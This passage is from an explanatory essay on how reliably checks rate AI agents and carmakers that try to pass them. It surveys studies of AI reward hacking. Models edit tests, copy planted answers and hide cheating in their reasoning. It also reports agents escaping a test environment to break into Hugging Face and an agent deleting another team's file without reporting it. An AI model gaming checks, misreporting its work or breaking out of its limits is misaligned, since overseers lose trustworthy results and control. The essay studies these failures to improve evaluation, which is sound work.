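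Wentworth's critics also point out that confirming a flaw is often much easier than finding one. A reviewer may not be able to tell whether a program is secure, but can confirm a reported weakness by watching someone exploit it. Other AI systems could search for the weaknesses, though they may be unable to find them in obfuscated arguments. Wentworth adds that people would seldom notice a flaw that is hard to recognise, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. His critics answer that researchers can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and can study fields where the truth eventually becomes known. That would at least show how quickly the difficulty grows.

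The two sides also disagree about how reliable a check must be. The critics think a reasonable chance of catching each problem is enough for delegation, as it is with fraud. Wentworth replies that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers do not have to find every error. A reasonable chance may be enough if each error does limited harm and the decider does not learn which errors get through. If one missed error could be disastrous, or if training rewards whatever passes, the check has to be sound.

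For a yes-or-no question, checking never has to be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the submission and solve the problem itself. This does not help someone who delegates a problem because they cannot solve it.

### Decisions that can come with a proof

Some decisions, such as whether a written policy allows access to a file, already have rules precise enough for a sound check. Where a policy covers too many possible requests for a computer to try them all, a decider could submit a proof that the features it cites are sufficient for its decision. Whether a program meets a formal specification is another such decision. Programmers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that making the specification match the intended behaviour took many rounds of revision.

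Planning decisions can also come with proofs. Anyone can check that a staff rota gives nobody two shifts at once. Even a claim that no better plan exists may have a short proof. Suppose a planner says that £200 is the most a bakery can earn from 100 kilograms of flour. If the planner adds that no product earns more than £2 per kilogram of flour, the owner can check this for each product and multiply by 100. If the figures for the flour and the earnings are correct, no planner can pass this check with a false limit.

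A lender could require a proof that a loan decision follows its lending rules, given the applicant's stated income and debts. The proof would not show that the stated income is accurate or that the applicant will repay.

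## Agents that can reach the scorer

People can rely on a proof checker only if it runs unaltered and they see its real verdict. An AI agent working on the same computer may be able to change both the checker and the verdict people see. Suppose a teacher marks an exam using an answer key and enters the marks in a spreadsheet that the pupils can edit. Full marks are then no evidence that a pupil answered correctly, even if the answer key is perfect.

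The wrong Django patches passed an unaltered test, but an agent that can reach the scorer may also be able to change the test, swap the problem for an easier one, or find the answer in a file or online. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with shortcuts like these and milder ones, such as skipping a verification step.

Changing the test or the problem makes the result false. A copied answer may well be right, but it doesn't show that the agent could have worked it out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this *solution contamination*, meaning that the agent uses information it would not have in the real setting that the test imitates. Copying matters most to people measuring an agent's ability, since someone who only needs the answer may not care where it came from.

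### Solving the puzzle or changing the test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies how models learn to interfere with a test. Each puzzle gives some numbers and a target, and the model has to reach the target by ordinary arithmetic, using each number once. For example, 3, 5 and 7 make 38 as 5 × 7 + 3. The model receives two files, one with the puzzle and a blank for the answer and one with the test, and it can edit both. It can therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle to one it can solve, or making the test accept any answer.

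The researchers also checked each answer against the original puzzle, but never used that result in the main training runs. They counted an attempt as a hack if it passed the test without solving the original puzzle.

They first trained eight ready-made models by reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to hack, the Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though hacking was always an easier way to earn the reward. EleutherAI had similar difficulty getting models to discover its planted loopholes.

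The results changed when the models were first trained on worked examples from a stronger model, as developers often do. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and about 1.2% of the examples they kept were hacks that the test had not caught.

The researchers then took the models that had not hacked, trained them on these examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then hacked more than 96% of the time. Two smaller models hacked less than 20% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly ever did. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model almost never hacked, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other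 remedy they tried.

In the arithmetic experiments, training could reinforce a trigger word only if the model already wrote it often enough. Here, fewer than 200 examples were enough to give some models a habit that training then amplified. A higher share of hacks had a stronger effect. One of the models that had stayed below 20%, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, reached about 80% when hacks made up at least 5% of a smaller set of 2,000 examples.

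The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had seen the examples probably also learned a particular method from them. It almost always changed the test, whereas the 3-billion-parameter model that had not seen them always changed the puzzle.

Some of this behaviour carried over to ordinary programming problems, where the models could see a few of the tests and wrote the expected outputs into their programs. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model judged to be cheating rose from 4% to 41% for one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 3% to 38% for another. These figures are approximate, because the monitor's agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial. They still support the worry that a model can learn a general habit of trying to pass the test instead of doing the task, though Zhang's small models showed no sign of this.

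### What an attacker can do and what a model does

Hao Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit the scoring software of eight widely used benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent got full or nearly full marks on six of them without solving any tasks. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer. The researchers mainly blame the benchmarks' failure to isolate the agent from the system that scored it.

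These results show what a purpose-built attacker can do, but they are not evidence that models earned their published scores this way. Audits of actual runs have found much less cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites Stein, Brown and colleagues, who examined 464 successful runs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. In 16 (3.4%), the agent had looked up a published solution or overwritten the tests. Han and colleagues, also cited there, found that agents with a search tool located the correct answers online for about 3% of questions.

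A model's *ability* to beat a check is whether it can do so when it tries. Its *tendency* is how often it tries when nobody has told it to. The Berkeley audit measured ability, and the audits of ordinary runs measured tendency together with success. A check that any competent attacker can beat may still give accurate results for a model, but only while that model seldom attacks it.

Models can understand a task and still often exploit its scorer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code, even though they showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. According to Buntz, the model did this in 100% of runs on some research tasks where it could see the scoring function.

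### Five models in the UK's cybersecurity tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into simulated systems to find a hidden string of characters called a flag. Checking whether the submitted string matches the real one is almost error-free. But the model may have found the right string by attacking a system outside the task or looking up the solution.

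AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules. A language model read the record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports that AISI ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each, and that all five tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

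AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts to cheat. The rates cover all detected attempts, many of which fail. AISI's staff manually review the run records before publishing any capability result, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated those results. A pass in these tests is therefore credible largely because people also examine how the model achieved it.

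Models' own accounts are not a reliable way to detect cheating. When AISI asked models about runs in which they had tried to cheat, they described the action as wrong less than half the time, though in some of the other cases they may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Training can make this reasoning even less informative. Khalifa and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model under heavier training pressure wrote reasoning that hid its intentions and continued to cheat.

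In one test, a mistake in AISI's set-up had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

AISI found that more capable models did not cheat more or less often than others, and concludes that the details of training matter more than capability alone. Other studies do find a link. In one cited by NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made standard test problems impossible to solve honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more. These results may be compatible, since AISI compared only five models, all near the frontier, and mostly on tasks with an honest solution. AISI also notes that even if more capable models cheat no more often, they may find methods that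 are harder to detect and do more damage.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for the answers to the evaluation. METR, which investigated the incident, concluded in August that they seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

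If the agents were after the answers, storing those elsewhere would remove most of the incentive to reach the scorer. If they were trying to understand the scorer, the incentive would remain wherever an agent is unsure what will earn a pass. Unlike an answer, which helps with one task, an understanding of the scorer can help with every task it grades.

Agents have also paid attention to their scorers in milder ways. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic undid part of a training run after agents learned to address reviewers their instructions had never mentioned. The agents had also learned to add excessive disclaimers, because one of the rewards was for honesty.

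### A measurement that ranges from 11 to 270 hours

METR summarises an AI model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

Counting every run in which the model cheated as a success gives the highest estimate, but it credits the model with work it did not do. Counting them all as failures gives the lowest estimate, which may be too harsh because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. Leaving the runs out would also bias the estimate if cheating is more common on difficult tasks, as it was in the train puzzles, because the remaining tasks would be easier on average than the original set.

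The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Testing the model more often would not narrow this range much, because the range comes from disagreement about how to interpret the runs. METR would need to know what the model could have done without cheating, and it can't learn that from the runs in which the model cheated.

### Why two rankings of cheating differ

Two public benchmarks now compare models' tendency to cheat. Phan and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released CheatBench in September 2026. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, and one of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking. The table combines CheatBench's overall rates with the Gray Swan rates reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

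| Model | CheatBench, September 2026 | Gray Swan, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable | 46% (version 5.1) | 4.1% (version 5.2) |
| GPT Astra | 47% (GPT-6) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 has a far lower rate than Gemini and Grok on both benchmarks, but the benchmarks differ on which of those two is worse, and their results differ most for Astra. They tested different versions of Astra and Fable, so some of the gap may be real improvement, though it is hard to say how much. In its announcement, Gray Swan (2026) identifies the model only as "GPT6-Astra" and gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the models with the lowest rates.

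The benchmarks also count different things. CheatBench gives an agent a difficult assignment, makes clear that the user expects honest work, and plants a clue to a way of cheating. In one assignment, a manager wants to assess the agent's skill at designing proteins, and an old log reveals where a colleague's accepted designs are stored. CheatBench counts it as cheating if the agent reads the designs, but not if it only notices the log. After several of its own designs were rejected, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's work because this would misrepresent its abilities, and opened the file in its next step.

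*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting this. CheatBench has no close equivalent to this scenario, since the agent copied nothing and may not have interfered with any scorer.

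Several CheatBench assignments are also impossible to pass honestly, although the agent isn't told so. In one, the agent must count the pieces in a jigsaw puzzle by eye, but the checker rejects the true count and accepts only a planted number. In another, the agent must write something that matches or beats a rival's piece, and the checker rates everything except a near copy as worse. The arithmetic experiments suggested that a loophole is most attractive when honest work seldom succeeds, and on these assignments it never does. CheatBench's rates therefore probably overstate how often the same agents would cheat on work they can do.

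Small changes to the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!", GPT-6 Astra's overall score fell from 47.4% to 2.8% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0% to 13.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell less, from 74.9% to 58.9%, and it rose to 79.6% when the reminder was instead to solve the problem itself and submit its own work. If the limits are more explicit in Gray Swan's scenarios than in CheatBench's, that alone could explain most of the difference for Astra.

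In a separate chess experiment, the researchers counted it as cheating if a model consulted a chess program within its reach, although the instructions left it unclear whether such help was allowed. One sentence originally said that the test measured the ability to beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do unaided. When the researchers changed that sentence to refer to playing "with other players", Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% and Fable's from 30% to zero, with 20 games in each condition.

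The software that connects a model to its tools, called a *harness*, also affects the result. On nine of CheatBench's categories, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% with Meta's own harness and 96.6% with a general-purpose one. The second figure would have moved it from second-best to the bottom of the ranking. Changing the harness had little effect on GPT-6 Astra's average, but its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games.

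So neither ranking measures honesty in general. The benchmarks agree most on large differences between models when both test the same versions, as with Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

### What a low rate is worth

Even if a model cheats in only 1% of runs, the share of its passes that are false depends on how often it succeeds honestly. If it solves 60 tasks out of 100 and cheats on one other, fewer than 2% of its passes are false. On harder work, where it solves one task in 100 and cheats on another, half of its passes are false. People who delegate work at the limit of a model's ability are in the second situation, and they are also the least able to spot a false pass by inspection.

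Even a low rate of successful tampering matters when a model gets many attempts. A model that cannot solve a task honestly but tampers successfully in 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one false pass in 100 independent attempts. If its developer then trains it on the attempts that passed, the false pass becomes a training example, as o4-mini's hacks did.

Scenario tests also cover only a small part of what an agent may encounter. Faisal reports that Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. The repeats show how consistently a model behaves in one situation, but they add no new situations. A model that never cheated in 25 randomly drawn scenarios could still be prone to cheat in up to about 11% of similar scenarios, at the usual 95% confidence level. The scenarios in real tests are not a random sample, because researchers can include only the kinds of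 cheating they have thought of. Phan and colleagues likewise say that a low score on their own benchmark means only that the agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall score on CheatBench. It did not cheat in five of the ten categories (writing, drawing, office work, board games and software), so a test limited to those would have found no cheating. But it opened planted proofs in 62% of the mathematics runs.

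CheatBench reports no sign that models behave well only because they suspect a test. Agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they voiced that suspicion and in 62.3% of the others. But the comparison is hard to interpret, because an agent already close to the bait has more reason to suspect a test.

Instructions and better training can still make a large practical difference. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, says that plain guardrails such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage cheating effectively, but he expects smarter models to find new ways around them. An organisation can reasonably rely on a low measured cheating rate if it uses one version of a model, with fixed instructions and tools, on tasks the model usually succeeds at, and measures again whenever one of these changes.

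However, that assurance depends on the decider's behaviour, and a checkability rating is supposed to describe the check. Tomašev and colleagues proposed "trustless" delegation, in which the check is supposed to make trust unnecessary. If a pass is reliable only because the agent chose not to interfere with the scorer, the delegator is still trusting the agent. Keeping the scorer out of the agent's reach would remove the need for that particular trust, whether or not the agent tends to interfere.

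## Car emissions measured on a known test cycle

Preventing the decider from interfering with the scorer is not enough if the decider knows exactly what the scorer will measure. European carmakers knew this for about two decades, because the official emissions test specified the car's speed at every second. Their case offers evidence that the AI experiments lack, because the test stayed the same for years while the pressure to do well on it grew, and drivers of more than a million cars recorded their actual fuel use.

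### What the European test was meant to predict

The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) determined a new car's official carbon dioxide (CO2) figure until regulators began replacing it in 2017. A driver ran the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds for about 20 minutes, while instruments analysed the exhaust. The fixed schedule made results comparable between cars. Carmakers ran most of the tests themselves, and according to the UK's Committee on Climate Change (2015), nobody officially rechecked the results under real-world conditions.

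Regulators expected that if official figures fell, emissions on the road would fall roughly in proportion, though they did not expect the cycle to match any particular driver's emissions. In 2009 the European Union (EU) set a mandatory limit on the average official figure of each carmaker's new cars, with penalties for exceeding it. Many countries also based car taxes on a car's official figure. A lower figure was therefore worth a lot of money to a carmaker, whether or not the car used less fuel on the road.

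### How the gap grew

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, has compared official and on-road emissions since 2012. Nearly all the carbon in fuel becomes CO2, so its researchers can calculate a car's emissions from the fuel it uses and the distance it covers. They define the *gap* as the difference between on-road and official emissions, divided by the official figure. A car rated at 100 grams per kilometre that emits 139 on the road has a gap of 39%.

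*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 sets of data from eight European countries, including drivers' logs, company fuel cards and magazine road tests. On average, new cars' estimated on-road emissions were about 8% above the official figure in 2001 and 39% above it in 2017, though the gap grew little after 2015. Between 2001 and 2017, the average official figure fell by 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, while estimated on-road emissions fell by only 10%.

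Changes in how people drive do not explain the trend. Since 1996, a Swiss motoring association has had professional drivers test about 20 popular models a year on roughly 3,000 km of roads, and it says that its drivers and their driving style have not changed. The gap it measured between road and official test results also rose by about 35 percentage points in two decades.

Ligterink, Smokers and colleagues (2016) report in *Supporting analysis on real-world light-duty vehicle CO2 emissions* that the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions in Dutch fuel-card data had stayed between 10% and 15% since the 1990s. Anyone rating the test in 2004 could reasonably have added 10% to 15% to each official figure and trusted the result. The gap was still about 12% in 2008, but it reached about 40% by 2014, when the same correction would have been much too small.

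The gap began to widen around 2007, two years before the law that introduced mandatory limits, so the timing matches only loosely. Carmakers may have been preparing for the limits or responding to taxes. But the test had not changed, so its accuracy when carmakers were under weak pressure was a poor guide to its accuracy when the pressure was strong.

### Lawful ways to lower the official figure

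Some choices about how to prepare the car and run the test widened the gap. The laboratory rollers have to imitate the resistance that a car meets from air and tyres on the road. To measure it, the carmaker drives the car on a track, puts it into neutral at high speed and times how quickly it slows down. The resisting force is the car's mass multiplied by its deceleration, so if a 1,500 kg car slows by 0.40 metres per second every second, the force is 600 newtons. If special tyres and a smooth track reduce the deceleration to 0.35, the force is 525 newtons, and every later laboratory test of that model imitates a car that is easier to move than the one on sale.

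ICCT's *Official vs. real-world road-load parameters in EU vehicle efficiency testing* (2016) compares official resistance figures for 19 cars with measurements by independent laboratories. The official figure was too low for every car. Using realistic values raised CO2 emissions by 0.7% to 14.5%, and by 7.2% on average. For models also sold in the United States, where regulators retest cars and publish the resistance figures, the average difference was 1.8%. According to TNO, a Dutch research organisation, carmakers could lower their test results a little further by adjusting the wheel alignment, charging the battery beforehand or starting with a warm car.

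Other choices changed the car itself. The NEDC included a lot of idling and slow driving, so a system that switches the engine off when the car stops saved more fuel in the test than on a typical journey. Air conditioning was off during the test, so making it more efficient did not improve the car's test result.

Real improvements can widen the gap between official and on-road emissions even when nobody breaks a rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the test a car emits 40 grams per kilometre through idling and cold starts and 120 through everything else, for a total of 160. On the road, with less idling and faster driving, these figures are 15 and 160, for a total of 175, which is 9% above the official figure. If engineers halve the emissions from idling and cold starts, the official figure falls by 20 grams, to 140, but on-road emissions fall by only 7.5, to 167.5. This widens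 the gap to 20%.

Ligterink and colleagues call the small gap of earlier years "accidental" because the test exaggerated some sources of emissions and left out others, and for a time the two errors roughly cancelled out. Engineers then had a reason to reduce the emissions that the test exaggerated.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap came from the way carmakers ran the tests. Tietge and colleagues cite estimates that tolerances in the laboratory procedure account for more than half of it and unrealistic resistance figures for more than a third. Ligterink and colleagues instead attribute the gap to four causes of similar size: driving conditions, equipment that the test left out, favourable testing within the rules, and technology suited to the test. Part of the disagreement may come from whether researchers are explaining the size of the gap or its growth. In Ligterink and colleagues'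 account, only the last two causes had increased since 2007, so those two account for about half of the gap but most of its growth.

### Volkswagen's test-recognizing software

Volkswagen's fraud concerned a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Diesel engines produce a lot of them, and reducing them can increase fuel use or wear out parts of the exhaust system. Volkswagen programmed some diesel cars to recognize an official test and run their emission controls fully only then. Software that weakens emission controls outside a test is known as a *defeat device*. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company in September 2015, it listed the clues the software used, including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. A car on rollers can reach motorway speed without anyone turning the wheel,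 which seldom happens on a road.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy while working for ICCT. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road. The EPA later said Volkswagen's cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

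The road results showed that emissions were high but not why. Establishing that the cause was deliberate took more than a year of further tests and questions. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. Californian regulators tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted to the test-detecting software only after the regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the next year without an explanation.

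### Tuning to a test and detecting it

A carmaker can tune a car to an emissions test by exploiting differences between the test and ordinary driving, without installing anything that recognizes the test. Regulators can remove many of these differences by making the laboratory procedure more realistic, with faster driving, ordinary tyres and the air conditioning on. This brings the official figure closer to what the car emits on the road.

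A more realistic test cycle does not stop a defeat device. The laboratory instruments measured the Volkswagen cars' exhaust correctly, but the cars behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road. A more precise procedure may be easier for software to recognize, because it follows the same pattern every time. To catch a defeat device, regulators need to measure emissions in conditions that the car cannot distinguish from normal use, or inspect the software.

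Some carmakers programmed diesel engines to reduce their exhaust cleaning in cold weather, which they said protected the engine. The software responded only to temperature, but the laboratory was always warm, so the cars were at their cleanest during the test. A laboratory test in the cold would expose this, but it would not expose software that detected the test from the steering wheel's position.

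Adding tests to a software suite likewise helps with incomplete coverage, but it may do nothing about an AI model that can tell a test from real use.

### The new laboratory test, road tests and fuel meters

The EU phased in a new laboratory procedure, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), between 2017 and 2020. It uses higher speeds, heavier test cars and stricter tyre rules. ICCT's *On the way to “real-world” CO2 values* found that official CO2 figures for 2018 cars were about 21% higher under the new test than under the old one.

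Owners' fuel records suggest that the new figures were much more accurate. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, estimate that real-world CO2 emissions from 2018 cars were 30% above the official figures from the old test and about 8% above those from the new one. Nearly all of this improvement came from raising the official figures by about 20% (1.30 / 1.08 ≈ 1.20), not from cleaner cars.

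Most new cars have also had to pass a road test for nitrogen oxides since September 2019. Portable instruments measure the exhaust in traffic, so the software can no longer recognize a test by the motionless steering wheel. The road test is limited to certain conditions, such as a range of temperatures, so manufacturers still have some room to tune cars for it. Official CO2 figures still come from the laboratory.

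The EU's third change was to require a fuel meter in every new car from 2021. The meter records the total fuel used and distance driven, and carmakers and national authorities report the readings. Díaz and colleagues analysed almost 8 million of these cars. The table gives their estimates of the gap under the new test. "Combustion cars" includes hybrids that drivers cannot plug in.

| Year of registration | Combustion cars, owners' records | Combustion cars, fuel meters | Plug-in hybrids, fuel meters |
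|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8% | no data | no data |
| 2021 | about 11% | 18% | 265% |
| 2023 | 12% | 19% | 401% |

For combustion cars, the gap has widened again slightly. The owners' records show a rise of about four percentage points in five years, with no further growth in 2024. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024), an earlier ICCT report, found a steeper rise, from 7.7% in 2018 to 14.1% in 2022, but the 2026 report uses different factors to convert fuel into CO2. The meters give higher figures than the owners' records, probably because the meter data include more company cars, whose drivers have less reason to save fuel.

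The rise from 18% to 19% in the meter data is small enough to depend on the method. The readings covered only 13% of cars registered in 2023, and expensive models were probably overrepresented. Díaz and colleagues weighted the sample to match all new cars. Without this weighting, the 2023 gap would be above 22%.

### Why plug-in hybrids are so far off

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery that the owner charges from the mains, or on its engine. Its official figure is a weighted average,

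official CO2 = u · B + (1 − u) · E,

where B is its emissions while drawing on the battery, E is its emissions once the battery is depleted, and u is the assumed share of driving on the battery. Regulators call u the *utility factor* and read it off a curve according to how far the car can go on a full charge.

Suppose B is 0, E is 150 grams per kilometre and u is 0.8. The official figure is then 30 grams. If owners do only 20% of their driving on the battery, the car emits 120 grams on the road, four times the official figure. A larger battery that raises u to 0.9 cuts the official figure to 15 grams. If owners don't charge it more often and still do 20% of their driving on the battery, the car still emits 120 grams on the road.

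In *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, the campaign group T&E reports that the average official figure for plug-in hybrids fell from 28 to 24 grams between 2023 and 2024, while on-road emissions rose from 138 to 145. The error in the official figure comes from an assumption about how owners use their cars, so better laboratory driving cannot fix it.

The EU adjusted the utility factor in 2025, but Peter Mock, who heads ICCT in Europe, told newmobility.news (2026) that the official figures are still inaccurate. The EU plans another adjustment in 2027, which T&E says carmakers are lobbying to cancel. Carmakers can therefore influence the check by lobbying as well as by how they design their cars.

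Fuel meters have been hard to exploit partly because little depends on them yet. The EU uses them to monitor the gap between fuel use in the test and on the road, and from 2030 it may adjust carmakers' results according to the readings. The readings would then become a check themselves, and carmakers would have a reason to influence what the meters record or which cars report. They would also have a reason to make cars that use less fuel on the road, which the old test rewarded only indirectly.

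### Where the comparison with AI fails

Carmakers were slow to find ways to lower test emissions without lowering road emissions, since a new model takes years to develop. Tietge and colleagues found that the gap between the two tended to jump when a carmaker redesigned a model. The gap took about a decade to go from under 10% to around 40%, so researchers publishing once a year could follow it. Egashira and colleagues trained language models on arithmetic, and the models needed only about 50 training steps to learn that near-misses would pass. An annual audit would be far too slow for a system that learns at that rate.

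There were also few deciders. The 19 largest makes accounted for about 89% of new cars in the EU between 2021 and 2023, and several of these belong to the same company. Investigators could examine each make, and a court could demand its internal documents. There are also few AI developers, but one model can make decisions for millions of users. Its written reasoning is also much weaker evidence of why it acted than a company's emails are of why the company did.

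Courts fined Volkswagen billions and sent some of its employees to prison, so other carmakers had good reason to obey the law. A fine can deter the company that trains an AI model, but the model could acquire something like a defeat device in training without anyone deciding to build one.

Physics also limited how wrong the official CO2 figures could be for combustion cars. Even a heavily tuned car had to move its own weight on the rollers, and most of the features that helped it in the test saved at least some fuel on the road. No similar limit applies when a single colon wins a judge model's approval. Fuel use is also easy to measure after the sale, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for much of the work that people want to delegate to AI, such as research or strategic advice.

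## How to rate a check against a decider that tries to pass it

A correction of 10% to 15% once worked for European emissions figures, but it reflected only the size of the test's errors at the time. It did not show how much carmakers could gain by exploiting those errors, or when the errors should be measured again.

### What a rating should report

A rating that allows for a decider trying to pass would report at least five things:

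- *Errors on honest attempts*, with the name of the decider that made the attempts, since the rate varies between honest deciders too.
- *The success of a named attacker*, with its instructions, the number of tries it had and what it could read. Rajan's hackability rate for one set of software tests more than doubled with a stronger attacker.
- *The direction of the errors*, with wrong passes and wrong rejections counted separately. A check that gives graded scores also needs its selection error, or how often it ranks the worse of two answers higher.
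- *Reach*, meaning whether the decider can alter the scorer or the records that the scorer reads.
- *An expiry condition*, such as a new version of the decider, further training against the check, or publication of the check's code.

Gupta and Joshi recommend a similar protocol for studies that train a model against a check. Researchers would report the check's version and settings, both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and a trusted score alongside the training score. They would also test more than one family of models and release the individual verdicts. Settings alone can greatly change how many correct answers a check accepts. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of reworded correct answers.

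According to Wan and colleagues, researchers who validate checks on robots use three measures: agreement with human labels, the performance of a policy trained on the check, and how the check behaves when someone searches for its errors. Agreement is the easiest to measure, but it is measured on attempts that nobody optimized to pass the check. The trained policy's performance is the most relevant measure for training, but the developer can measure it only after training the policy, whereas a search for errors can be run beforehand.

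### Searching for wrong passes before training

Software testers find bugs by *fuzzing*, or running a program on many deliberately awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this to checks. The method starts with tasks whose answers are known and alters the answers in set ways, for example by adding a second, contradictory answer. It runs each altered answer through both the check and a stricter version of it. A wrong answer that passes the check but fails the stricter version points to a loophole. The developer closes the loophole and repeats the search with new variants.

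Ray tested this on checks with planted bugs. The faulty arithmetic check accepted 83% of the wrong answers, and the strict one accepted none. Those rates are weak evidence about ordinary checks, because Ray chose both the bugs and the answers. The speed of the search is more informative. In 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, a program that picked from a fixed pool of answer templates, without seeing the check's code, needed at most two tries to find a wrong answer that passed. It needed at most four in the other six.

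Fuzzing also shows which repairs are worth making. When Ray required a clearly marked final answer, wrong passes fell from 100 to 28 out of 120. Rejecting contradictory answers removed none of the remaining 28, but comparing numbers more strictly removed them all.

A low error rate can mislead in these tests. Ray ran jsonschema, an open-source program that checks the format of structured data, on 80 faulty commands. It accepted none of them, but it also failed to read any of them, so the result is no evidence that it can tell a good command from a bad one. Another open-source program, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on how strict the task is meant to be.

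The experiments run on an ordinary computer. The main work is writing the strict version, which only approximates the true standard. Fuzzing won't reveal a mistake that both versions share, and it covers only the kinds of alteration that somebody thought of.

### Unseen checks and fresh samples

Developers can also keep a second check out of training and compare the two scores. Ray did this with 20 short programs, 16 of them wrong. A check that used visible tests and accepted printed output passed all 16 wrong programs, while a check with hidden tests rejected them all and accepted the four correct ones. If a gap opens between two such scores during training, the model may be learning to pass the visible check.

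A hidden check becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who keeps whichever version of a model scores best on it is selecting for passing it, though much more slowly than training would. Comparing the hidden check with the rewarded one also fails if the same trick works on both, as happened with some pairs of language-model judges.

The most direct way to rate a check is to take a random sample of the decider's decisions that passed it and re-examine them with a slower, more reliable method. If none of 300 sampled decisions is wrong, the true share of wrong passes is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. At half an hour each, re-examining them takes 150 hours, and the result applies only to the version of the decider that produced the sample.

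A check's measured error rate can go out of date quickly. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run that rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising. A developer who measured errors only before training would have missed the drop.

### Attack and repair

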